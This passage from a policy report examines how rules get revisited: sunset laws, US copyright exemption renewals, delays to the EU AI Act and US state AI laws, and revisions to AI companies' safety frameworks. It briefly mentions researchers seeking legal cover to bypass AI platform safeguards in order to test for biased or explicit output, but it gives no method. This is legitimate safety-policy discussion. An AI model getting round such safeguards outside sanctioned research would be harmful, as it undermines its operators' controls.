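Apart from air quality, the programmes that qualified deal with aircraft safety, medicines after approval, human nutrition and animal nutrition. In aircraft safety, accidents trigger reviews instead of a schedule. The National Transportation Safety Board keeps teams ready to investigate every civil aviation accident, and it advises the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft, on what to change. Congress made the board independent in 1975, after cargo doors failed on DC-10 airliners and critics accused the manufacturer, the aviation agency and the White House of resisting the board's advice. The board has since made well over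 10,000 recommendations for all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities have carried out more than 80%. That share counts easy and hard recommendations equally, but it is far better than the highway programme's record.

The nutrition programmes show that scheduled reviews can lapse when they lose funding. Panels of scientists used to update the recommended daily amounts of vitamins and other nutrients about every five years. Their core funding ended in 1995, and organisers have since had to find sponsors for each review separately. A 2008 review of vitamin D and calcium needed funding from nine government agencies. The same happened to the reviews of animal feed standards.

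All five programmes separate the people who assess the evidence from the people who decide whether to change the rule. This probably helps, since an agency that wrote a rule has reasons to defend it. But the survey looked closely only at the programmes that worked, so some failed ones may have had the same separation.

Where the survey traces how planned adaptation began, the push came from outside the agency. Officials gave several reasons for their reluctance, some of them good. A rule that may soon be softened is harder to enforce, and an agency that keeps changing its rules can look weak or open to political pressure. Officials also said that their budgets barely covered new rules. McCray and colleagues had expected more enthusiasm from companies and public-interest groups, which spend heavily on fighting new rules in court. They speculate that companies prefer a poor rule to a changing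 one, and that public-interest groups fear being outspent if every rule is repeatedly reopened.

### What happens when the default is expiry

A sunset clause should overcome this reluctance, because the rule ends if nobody acts. Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* (2026) distinguishes a clause in a single statute from a general sunset law, which puts many agencies or programmes through regular reviews. In Texas, for example, each agency first evaluates itself. Sunset commission staff then analyse its performance, costs and whether the state still needs it, and the commission holds public hearings. Colorado passed one of the first general sunset laws in 1976. By 2010, according to a Mercatus Center table, 33 states had some form of sunset review. Florida abolished its version in 2011.

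Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt's *An Iridescent Sunset* (2025) uses yearly data from 1963 to 2022 to estimate the effect of sunset laws on output per person in US states. It compares changes in states that adopted a sunset law with changes in states that had not. Quandt's summary for the Archbridge Institute reports an average gain of about 27%, or $9,000 a person, within ten years. For laws that review agencies, the Cicero Institute's *New Research* gives a range of 27% to 60%.

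These figures are too large to accept without question. A 27% gain over ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth a year. Output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year over the long run, so a sunset law would have had to more than double the growth rate. Closing some weak state agencies is very unlikely to have done that. Many states passed their laws within a few years of one another, so the comparison may reflect something else that favoured those states afterwards, such as energy prices or migration to the South and West.

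In Quandt's own checks, the average gain became meaningfully smaller when states without a good match were dropped, and some groups of adopting states showed losses. Quandt also works for the Cicero Institute, which campaigns on state policy. The study is better evidence about when any gains arrive than about how large they are. The gains tapered off about five years after adoption, which Quandt attributes to the first round of reviews clearing out a backlog of low-value agencies and rules. Later rounds had less to remove, and agencies learned to survive them.

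Tennessee's law is closer to what a technology regulator might use, because it applies to individual rules. Since 1991, new agency rules have expired within a year unless the legislature renewed them. Jones and Quandt compared Tennessee with a weighted mix of states that had resembled it before 1991, and estimated a gain of about $3,000 a person. This method cannot separate the law's effect from that of anything else that changed in Tennessee at about the same time. New Hampshire and Utah, which also put expiry dates on rules, had gains too small to distinguish from chance.

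Bar-Siman-Tov reports in *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* that most temporary laws in Israel's parliament, the Knesset, did expire. This contradicts a common assumption among critics of sunset clauses that legislatures renew everything. Temporary laws also rose from 3.49% of all laws in the first Knesset to 15.41% in the nineteenth. Yet he found little connection between these laws and the purposes that scholars assign to them, such as experimenting with a policy and learning from the result, so a law may expire on time without anyone having studied whether it worked.

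The main evidence from Europe is *Effectiveness of sunset legislation and review clauses* (Wegrich, Shergold and colleagues, 2005), a review for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. It examined the research literature and the use of these clauses in nine countries and the European Union, and concluded that the clauses had done little to reduce the burden of regulation. One reason is that a rule's supporters know when it will expire and can organise to keep it. The ministry, specialist agency and interest groups behind a rule know the subject and want the same thing, while the officials in charge of cutting red tape have no equally strong natural allies.

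The review also found that governments often add these clauses for other reasons, either because they are unsure what a law will do or because they need votes for a controversial bill, such as one on counterterrorism. Evaluators then usually check whether the law achieved its aim and pay little attention to what it cost the people who had to comply. Wegrich and colleagues wanted evaluators to count those costs too. Evaluators who ignore compliance costs are unlikely to recommend removing a duty, which is a problem for any law that depends on review clauses, including the EU's AI Act.

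These studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Jones and Quandt measured the output of whole states, Bar-Siman-Tov counted laws that ended, and the Bertelsmann review looked for lighter regulation. They also covered different kinds of law. Many temporary laws may meet a passing need and have few defenders afterwards, whereas a standing safety regulation has an agency and an industry organized around it. A legislature could therefore let most of its temporary laws expire without changing the overall burden of regulation. None of the three studies tested whether rules fitted the facts better after a review, which is what a regulator of fast-moving technology most needs to know.

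### Copyright exemptions that expire every three years

The US has put one set of technology rules in its copyright law through the same review nine times. Since 1998, section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act has banned people from breaking the digital locks that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a film disc or the code that keeps a car's owner out of its software. The ban can apply even when the person wants to do something copyright law allows, such as showing a short film clip in a lecture.

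Congress expected the ban to block some lawful uses it could not foresee, so it allowed temporary exemptions. Every three years the Librarian of Congress decides which to grant, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The exemptions lapse at the end of each three-year period unless the Librarian adopts them again, but the ban has no expiry date. If the Librarian does nothing, the restriction therefore returns, as with the suspended affiliates rule.

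For the first six rounds, supporters of an exemption had to prove their case with new evidence each time, even if nothing had changed and nobody objected. The work grew as the number of exemptions rose. The first round, in 2000, had two exemptions and 392 public comments. By 2015 there were 22 exemptions and about 100 times as many comments, according to Copyright and Technology's *Copyright Office Releases Results of Section 1201 Study* (2017). That year the American Foundation for the Blind took part in three rounds of comments and sent two representatives to a hearing to keep an unopposed exemption for reading e-books aloud.

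Some of the 2015 exemptions also took effect late. Other federal agencies worried about the safety of letting people modify vehicle software and probe devices for security flaws, so the Librarian delayed the exemptions for those activities by a year, a third of their three-year term.

### The shortened renewal

AAU (2016), an association of research universities, was among those asking for relief. In its comments to the Office, it proposed that existing exemptions continue unless an opponent could show why they should not. The Office replied that the statute did not allow this because it requires a fresh decision for every three-year period. But the Office concluded that a fresh decision could rest on old evidence if that evidence was still reliable. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions To Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2017) set out a new procedure on that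 basis, and the Office first used it for the 2018 exemptions.

A supporter now fills in a short form, explains in a paragraph or two why people still need the exemption, and swears from personal knowledge that nothing important has changed. To challenge the renewal, opponents must offer what the Office calls "meaningful opposition", meaning evidence that the old record is no longer reliable, such as a new court decision or a change in the market. If they do, the exemption goes through the full process as if it were new; otherwise, the Register recommends renewing it.

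Renewals immediately took less work. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2018) reports that the exemption for e-books, which had taken so much effort in 2015, now needed only a four-paragraph statement. The Office received no meaningful opposition to any renewal, and the Librarian readopted every exemption from 2015. Supporters could spend their time on new proposals. Three years later, the Register again recommended renewing every exemption, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Eighth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2021).

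The new procedure clearly lowered the cost of renewing exemptions, but this run of renewals does not prove that it saved any that would otherwise have lapsed. Many had already been through several rounds, and the Office would probably have granted the unopposed ones again. In the terms of the earlier model, the Office reduced the cost of a revision for the parts of the rule that had not changed, without lengthening the interval between revisions for the parts that had.

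One exemption did lapse, because nobody filed a petition to renew it. In 2021 the Librarian had allowed people with physical disabilities to bypass locks on video games so that they could use alternative controllers. The Copyright Office thought the case was strong enough for Congress to make the exemption permanent, but the Register said she could not recommend renewal without a petition (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). The Librarian renewed every exemption for which someone had filed one. Even a very easy renewal can be a risk for small groups without a lawyer to track deadlines. The Office has asked Congress to let unopposed exemptions continue without a petition, which would remove that risk.

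Easy renewal can also become a formality. One exemption lets authors use film clips in multimedia e-books, and petitioners have repeatedly justified it with much the same account of one professor's unfinished series. The U.S. Copyright Office eventually suggested that they report some progress on the series or find another author who relied on the exemption. In *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026), the notice that opened the current round, the Office advised supporters of other long-standing exemptions to provide up-to-date evidence too.

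### The 2024 decision on AI research

In 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, petitioners used the same review to ask the Office for an exemption for research on the trustworthiness of generative AI systems. They wanted to test whether the systems produced biased, sexually explicit or infringing material, and feared that bypassing a platform's safeguards, including its account checks, would break the law.

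Opponents called the proposal too broad and premature. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which the Register must consult, supported an exemption. It thought section 1201 did not apply to most of the planned research, but that certain prompts might count as breaking a lock. It also believed researchers who said the law was discouraging their work.

The Register recommended refusal, and the Librarian agreed. The Register thought the researchers' difficulties came from the companies' control over their own platforms, so an exemption would not help. A company can close a researcher's account, for instance, whether or not the researcher has broken copyright law. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes an official as saying that the refusal was "not a statement by us regarding the underlying policy".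 The Register's reasoning is sound but incomplete. The refusal left researchers with less protection than an exemption would have given them, because a lawyer can rely on an exemption more safely than on an opinion that the law probably does not apply.

A fixed schedule therefore got the question heard early, but the reviewers could act on only a small part of the problem. The Librarian wrote that the process was "ill-suited to address fundamental policy issues with new technologies" and urged Congress to take up AI research. The Office has met this limit before, because it cannot exempt people who make or sell tools for breaking locks. A car owner may have the right to get into the car's software but no lawful way to buy the tools. In 2017 the Office advised Congress to consider permanent exemptions for repair and wider ones for security testing, and in 2024 it was still renewing temporary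 versions of both. The regular renewals may have made it easier for Congress to leave the statute alone, though Congress could have had many other reasons.

### The cycle now under way

The tenth round began in June 2026. The U.S. Copyright Office received 43 renewal petitions and intends to recommend renewing all but one of the existing exemptions (*Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*, 2026). The remaining exemption, which allows people to bypass locks on medical devices to repair them, is the first to return to full review because of opposition since the new procedure began.

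Three organisations opposed renewing that exemption in the 2024 round, citing medical safety rules and a recent Supreme Court decision on fair use, but the Register found neither argument sufficient. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the exemption as reasonable, according to Mealey's *D.C. Circuit Affirms Medical Device Repair Exemption For DMCA* (2026). The next month, the Office found that opponents had met its test, so repair companies must now make their full case again, with the first comments due on 7 December 2026. The shortened procedure has thus focused the work on the exemption in dispute, but a company that invested in repairing hospital equipment cannot count on its right to do so beyond October 2027.

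The new exemptions will last 36 months, from October 2027 to October 2030, and the Office will have spent about 16 months on them. Because the process is so long, someone with a new problem can wait more than three years for an exemption. Petitions were due on 24 August 2026. A researcher who discovered in September that a digital lock was blocking a new kind of AI test would have to petition in the next round. If that round keeps the same timetable, no exemption could take effect until October 2030, more than four years later. Shortening the interval to two years would help less than it seems, because the Office would be reviewing almost constantly. Allowing urgent petitions between rounds would help more, but Congress would probably have to change the statute first.

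## Update clauses and delays in EU and US state AI laws

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with unusually extensive provisions for updating it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can change some parts by itself, must review others every year and must report on most of the rest every four years. The biggest revision so far was made by a separate law, without using these provisions. That law came into force in July 2026, six days before many of the rules on high-risk AI were due to apply, and postponed them by 16 months. US states have also delayed or rewritten AI laws before companies had to comply with them.

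### What can change, and how quickly

The Act bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and imposes duties on "high-risk" AI. These duties apply to systems used in eight listed areas, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and to AI built into products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models. The review dates below come from *Article 112*, the European Commission's official online text of the Act's review clause.

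| Part of the Act | How it can change | Scheduled review |
|---|---|---|
| Training-compute threshold for general-purpose models | Delegated act | None of its own |
| High-risk uses within the eight areas | Delegated act | Yearly |
| The eight areas themselves | New legislation | By August 2028, then every four years |
| Prohibited practices | New legislation | Yearly |
| Transparency duties and governance | New legislation | By August 2028, then every four years |
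| Core definitions and the Act as a whole | New legislation | By August 2029, then every four years |

A delegated act is fairly quick. Once the Commission sends one to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, they have three months to object and can extend that by another three. Drafting and consultation take additional time. The Commission's power to adopt these acts lasts five years and then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. The US cybersecurity law instead required Congress to renew it, and it lapsed twice because Congress did not act in time.

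The Commission can use a delegated act to add a high-risk use only if the use falls within one of the eight areas. Chatbots that offer emotional support would be hard to add this way, because none of the areas is about health or companionship. Adding a new area would take legislation, and the first review of the areas is not due until August 2028.

The AI Act is one of eight major laws on the digital economy that the EU passed between 2022 and 2024, and on paper it is still easier to update than most of the others. Nearly all eight require reviews, usually every three to five years. The Cyber Resilience Act's first review is not due until 2030. Only the AI Act and the Chips Act name specific indicators for reviewers to examine. None of the eight allows a member state or a national regulator to start a revision. The AI Act partly makes up for this with a board of national representatives that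 can recommend amendments, but the Commission decides whether to act on them.

### The redesign after ChatGPT

The European Commission's first draft of the EU AI Act, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by purpose. A system for diagnosing patients would be high-risk, and one for writing stories would not. The drafters avoided naming particular techniques so that the law would last. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, people used the same model for medical questions, stories and computer code, so it did not fit into any one of the draft's categories. Parliament responded by adding rules for general-purpose models that apply whatever people use the models for.

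The timing was lucky because the Act was still under negotiation, so legislators could add a chapter to the draft. If they had adopted the Act in mid-2022, they would have needed a new law to make the same change. That would have been slower but possible, since the EU later amended the Act in about eight months. But that amendment mostly postponed or lightened duties, which companies welcomed. A law imposing new duties on the largest AI companies would probably have met more resistance.

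The episode also shows a weakness in the Act's quick procedures. They let the Commission change numbers and lists, but the problem in 2022 was with the categories themselves.

### The training-compute threshold

The Act's threshold for systemic risk is still 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended up to 27 July 2026. Developers of models above the threshold must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

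Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that the computing power used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. If that pace has held, training compute has grown about 25-fold in the 28 months since the Act entered into force. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. At that pace, the tenfold increase would offset only about 20 months of growth, so the threshold would still be lower relative to the leading models than it was when the Act entered into force.

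Whether it should keep that position is less clear. The Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But better hardware makes large training runs cheap and common, which is a reason to raise it if the aim is to cover only the leading models. The Commission therefore has to decide the threshold's purpose before it can decide the level, and a faster procedure would not help with the first decision.

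The Commission seems to have taken up the question. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but ranked the other criteria for systemic risk lower. Putting the threshold first resembles how the MTOPS limit was handled, but it is easier to defend here because the Act does not rely on the threshold alone.

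A developer above the threshold can argue that its model poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is as capable or influential as those above it. These case-by-case decisions correct some of the errors caused by an outdated threshold without revising it, and developers of other models don't have to change anything. They work best while few models are near the threshold. If dozens of developers a year contested the presumption of systemic risk, moving the threshold would take less work.

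### The first yearly review took 21 months

The European Commission's first yearly assessment of the AI Act's high-risk uses and prohibited practices is dated 20 May 2026, more than 21 months after the Act entered into force (*Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2026).

The review was based on evidence that was months old by the time it was published. Officials consulted member states in May and June 2025 and the public in June and July. They also examined 3,791 AI incidents from January 2024 to the end of May 2025, using an OECD database compiled largely from news reports. The newest of these incidents was almost a year old when the review came out.

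Almost half of the incidents fell outside the Act or under other EU laws, such as those on privacy and copyright. The Commission looked closely at about 30%, or roughly 1,100, and found one possible gap in the prohibitions, for AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. It proposed no change to the high-risk list. It marked several subjects for monitoring, including emotional-support chatbots, debt collection and addictive design.

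Most member states thought it was too early to change anything, and the Commission agreed. The prohibitions had applied only since February 2025, nobody could enforce them yet, and the high-risk rules did not apply at all. That position is reasonable, but it makes a yearly review nearly pointless in the early years. In the public consultation, about 10% of the 547 respondents proposed new prohibitions and about 20% proposed additions to the high-risk list. These figures are weaker support for leaving the lists alone than they might seem, because the Commission counted people who skipped the question as satisfied with the current text.

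The review also contained little about cost. To remove a use from the high-risk list, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a high risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. It cannot remove a use on the grounds that the resulting duties are expensive and achieve little. Wegrich and colleagues had found that earlier European reviews also neglected compliance costs. Companies got relief in 2026 through separate legislation.

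### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law to amend the AI Act and two related laws. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council approved it on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

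| Provision | Earlier date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in the eight areas | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

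According to the preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), legislators delayed the high-risk requirements because standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that tell companies how to comply, and because member states were late in setting up enforcement authorities. Legislators concluded that keeping the August 2026 date risked significantly increasing costs, though the preamble gives no figure. The European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026) describes the postponement as a way "to prevent legal uncertainty".

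Companies could have complied without the standards, but they would have been guessing what regulators would accept and might have had to redo the work when the standards appeared. They had a better excuse than the firms in the first section's example of a failed deadline, because the governments and standards bodies weren't ready either.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. In her view, the Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and the same demands will take effect in December 2027. Most of the high-risk requirements do survive, but some of the changes reduce work. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. Makers of AI-enabled machinery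 will mostly follow the machinery law instead of the AI Act, and more medium-sized companies get lighter treatment.

By contrast, the civil-rights network EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the amendments weaken several safeguards, although it welcomes the decision to keep a duty to assess effects on fundamental rights. It also calls the new ban on intimate images "rushed" and says legislators should have used the yearly review instead.

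That procedural complaint is only partly convincing. The review can end in a recommendation, but banning a practice takes legislation either way. The Commission had heard about the problem from the public by July 2025 and published its finding ten months later, less than four weeks before Parliament's vote. Waiting for a separate proposal based on the review would have left the gap open longer. However, a slower process might have produced a better definition, and legislators had to write several pages explaining what the ban covers.

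### A fixed date or a trigger

The Commission had first proposed that the high-risk rules for the eight areas start six months after it confirmed that enough standards and guidance were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest. Parliament and the Council dropped that condition and kept 2 December 2027 as the only start date.

The trigger would have tied the start of the rules to whether supporting measures were ready. But companies would have had as little as six months' notice, and the Commission would have had to judge when support was "sufficient", a judgement open to lobbying. A fixed date is easier to plan for, as long as companies believe it will hold, but the standards could be late again. Under the preamble, the Commission is to have supporting measures ready in time, but some are due close to the deadline. Guidance on how to monitor high-risk systems after sale, for instance,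 is due on 2 September 2027, three months before the first rules apply.

Another option is to let rules take effect on schedule but delay enforcement, as the EU did for general-purpose models. Those rules took effect on 2 August 2025, even though the code of practice explaining how to follow them had come out only on 10 July. The Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, so for a year developers had legal duties but faced little risk of penalty for mistakes. The same approach could have worked for high-risk systems, though less well. The handful of large developers of general-purpose models can talk to the Commission directly, whereas thousands of companies use AI in hiring or lending, and many have no lawyer who specialises in AI.

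### What the delay did to companies that had prepared

A company that prepared for the August 2026 deadline lost less than one whose product became illegal under a revised chip rule, because most of its compliance work will still count in December 2027. Suppose it spent 10 units of money on compliance and could otherwise have earned 8% a year on that money. Spending it 16 months too early cost about 1.1 units. The company also had to keep its records up to date in the meantime, and competitors who waited avoided both expenses.

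The eight months before the delay became law were probably worse. From November 2025 companies knew that a postponement was likely, but the legal deadline was still August 2026, so a cautious company had to keep preparing for a date that few people expected to hold. If the Commission had made its proposal a year earlier, when the standards were already running late, companies could have planned around the new date. Instead, companies that counted on a delay did better than those that prepared for the legal deadline, which may encourage some to wait again in 2027.

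The delay also weakens the Act's reviews. In its May 2026 report, the Commission expected better evidence once the high-risk rules applied and the sandboxes opened. Legislators then postponed both but kept the review dates. The four-year review of governance is due by 2 August 2028, only eight months after the rules for the eight areas start and the same day the rules for regulated products start. Reviewers must report on national authorities' resources and the fines those authorities have imposed, but there may be hardly any fines by then.

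### Products and models already on the market

The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply. The postponement moved that cut-off too, so more products will qualify. The European Parliament and Council also clarified that a single unit on the market before the cut-off is enough to exempt later units of the same design. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a CV-screening system on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling that design without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that launches two days later must meet all of them.

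The exemption ends if the company makes a significant change to the design. It could be long for a lift or a medical scanner, which may stay the same for years, but AI software changes often, so its exemption might last only until the next major version, depending on how regulators interpret "significant". Until then, the company has a reason not to change an old system, even to make it safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they have changed.

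Developers of general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make them comply, while later models had to comply from the start. Since companies often replace their best models within a year, the two extra years could cover a model's whole commercial life. A developer could therefore have benefited from releasing a model in July 2025 instead of August.

The release dates give little sign that companies rushed to launch before the cut-off. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, both within a week after it. Companies that badly wanted the extra time would surely have tried to launch a few days earlier. xAI did release Grok 4 in July, but competition explains that launch just as well. Three releases are too few to settle the matter, and the dates don't show whether anyone considered the deadline. The benefit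 of launching early was also small, because each developer needed a compliance process for its next model anyway and the Commission could not fine anyone for another year.

### California and New York

US states use simpler ways to keep their laws current. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and puts most of its duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and review it every year. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of the models and developers it covers.

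The department cannot make the changes itself. New California laws normally take effect on 1 January of the following year, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would usually change the law in January 2028 at the earliest. This process is slower than an EU delegated act, but the advice will be public and regular, and legislators can combine the year's changes in one bill. The act also requires the department to consider whether developers can work out before training a model if the law will apply to it. This is a sensible test for any revised threshold, because a developer can't easily undo a training run that has exceeded the threshold.

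Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law. Companies knew the direction of the changes from the day of signing, and those preparing for California's law could reuse much of their work. Some differences remain. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that developers have 15 days to report a serious incident in California and 72 hours in New York. New York also requires developers to register.

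Kwon and Casper are more concerned about how quickly the disclosures themselves go out of date. Both states require quarterly summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, and a company may change such a model continuously without releasing a new version. Neither law defines which changes require an update between reports. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, models' time horizons grow by nearly 80% in three months, so a summary can be accurate when a company files it and badly out of date before the next one. The EU's code of practice instead requires a new assessment when a model's capabilities change materially, but as Kwon and Casper point out, the developer decides what counts as material. A fixed quarterly date leaves less room for dispute, and the two approaches would work better together than either alone.

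### Colorado's repeated delays

Colorado's AI law covers many of the same uses of AI as the EU's high-risk rules, including decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 with reservations and urged legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They could not agree on changes, and in August 2025 they postponed it to 30 June 2026. In 2026 they rewrote the law and postponed it again.

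Colorado's approach was harder on companies than the EU's delay. A European company that prepared early mostly lost time, since the requirements stayed largely the same. Colorado's governor said at the start that the law's contents should change but couldn't say what the new version would require, which gave companies a strong reason to put off complying. New York also changed its law after the legislature had passed it, but settled the main changes before the governor signed it.

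Colorado's legislators may still have been right to revise the law. Correcting a bad rule before it applies costs less than correcting it after companies have built their systems around it, and no company loses a product it was already selling. The legislators did the damage earlier, by passing the law first and then taking two years to decide what it should contain.

### Federal proposals to override state laws

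Companies in the United States also have to consider whether state laws will stay in force. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The executive order cannot repeal state laws, but the task force could stop a state from enforcing one by winning a lawsuit.

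Supporters of an override have a good argument that it would make rules change less often for national companies. If four states each revised their AI laws every two years, at different times, a national company would face a new version every six months on average. With a single federal law on the same schedule, it would face one every two years. The argument is weaker when states copy one another, as New York did with California, because one set of changes can then satisfy several laws.

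Overriding state AI laws without a federal replacement would have avoided frequent revision only by removing the rules. The ten-year ban would have kept states from responding to AI capabilities that emerged before 2035. Federal rules would also need updating. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the Senate the day SB 53 became law, would require yearly updates to Congress. Kwon and Casper object that the bill treats deployment as a single event, although companies often deploy systems gradually.

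The threat of an override can discourage compliance even if Congress never passes one, as the yearly vote on China's tariffs discouraged trade. The effect on frontier developers is probably small. Most of SB 53's requirements overlap with the EU's code of practice and with safety frameworks the companies had already written, so little of their spending on compliance would be wasted if Congress overrode the state law. A lender that has to change how it makes loan decisions for Colorado alone would lose much more if that state's law were overridden, so it has more reason to delay complying.

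## How AI companies revise their own safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a company's published statement of which dangerous capabilities it tests its AI models for and what it will do if a model has them. For example, a company might promise that once a model can seriously help people with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, the company will block such requests and guard the model against theft. Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies have followed.

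Company safety frameworks are the most frequently revised rules on frontier AI. Anthropic issued five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. These rules are also unusual because companies write them for themselves. Revising a framework costs the company little, and loosening it can save money. The burden falls on people who relied on the old text, such as staff, customers and governments. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, so a company that revises its commitments also changes what the state can fine it for.

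Many of the promises are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Most companies write that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development. Such vague promises rarely need changing, so a company that often revises its framework is not necessarily less reliable than one that never does.

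### What companies changed and what they told readers

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how much a reader could learn about a revision from the company's own account of it, such as a change log or blog post. Seven of the twelve companies had published more than one version of their framework. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions: four from xAI, two each from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one each from OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean internet company Naver.

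For each pair of versions, Zhu used the AI model Claude to match every commitment in the older one with its counterpart in the newer one, then checked part of the results. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, the threshold, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted, but rewording that kept the obligation equally strong did not. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that a commitment had changed, and in which direction.

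xAI published no account of its revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes.

| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That the commitment, or its type, had changed, and in which direction | 140 | 36% |
| The subject of the change, but not its direction or substance | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about it | 118 | 30% |

Zhu's headline figure, that 64% of changes were "silent", combines the last two rows. Only the 30% were undisclosed in the ordinary sense.

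Across all twelve pairs, 306 material changes affected existing commitments, and 230 of them (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. The companies also added 173 new commitments. If these count as changes too, the share falls to 48%.

Companies were less open about weakenings than about strengthenings, but the gap was clear only under the broad definition of a silent change. Under that definition, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Under the narrow definition, the figures were 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be chance. Companies therefore left out both kinds of change about equally often, but were more likely to be vague about the weakenings they did mention.

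The study's main limitation is that no one besides Zhu independently judged the changes. Claude models did all the repeat checks, and Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies studied. On whether a company had announced a change, Zhu and two Claude models agreed less often than the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the share of changes with no disclosure at all fell from 53% to 30%, while the broad figure fell only from 67% to 64%, so the broad figure is more robust. Zhu also counted a dropped promise to pause the same as a slightly shorter list of tests.

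OpenAI, for example, loosened its framework's commitment to outside testing. In December 2023 the company promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" so that outsiders could test its models. The April 2025 version leaves outside evaluation to OpenAI's discretion, and this change is not among the twelve items in its change log.

Meta replaced its framework file without changing the version number. One edit in the new file changed "internal deployment" to "closed deployment" in a list of ways to release a model. This only clarified the text, since the list still covered the same kinds of release. Another edit, which looks just as small, removed the words "match or" from the description of which models the framework covered, so it no longer included models that only equalled the best existing ones.

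### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

The reasons in this table come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which includes a change log going back to the first version.

| Version | Months since last change | Main changes | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | | Promise to pause if safety measures fall behind | |
| 2.0, October 2024 | 13 | Full assessments after six months of improvements instead of three; fewer fixed test methods | Frequent testing crowded out thorough testing; fixed methods went out of date |
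| 2.1, March 2025 | 5½ | More detailed thresholds; no duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Capabilities do not come in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | 1½ | Security standard excludes more kinds of insider | Theft by insiders added little to the risks in question |
| 3.0, February 2026 | 9½ | Pause commitment dropped; risk reports and public safety goals added | One company pausing alone could make the world less safe |
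| 3.1, April 2026 | 1 | New wording for the automated research threshold | Closer to the original intent |
| 3.2, April 2026 | 1 | A trust that oversees the company can request outside reviews | None given |
| 3.3, May 2026 | 1 | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Closer to the threat of concern |
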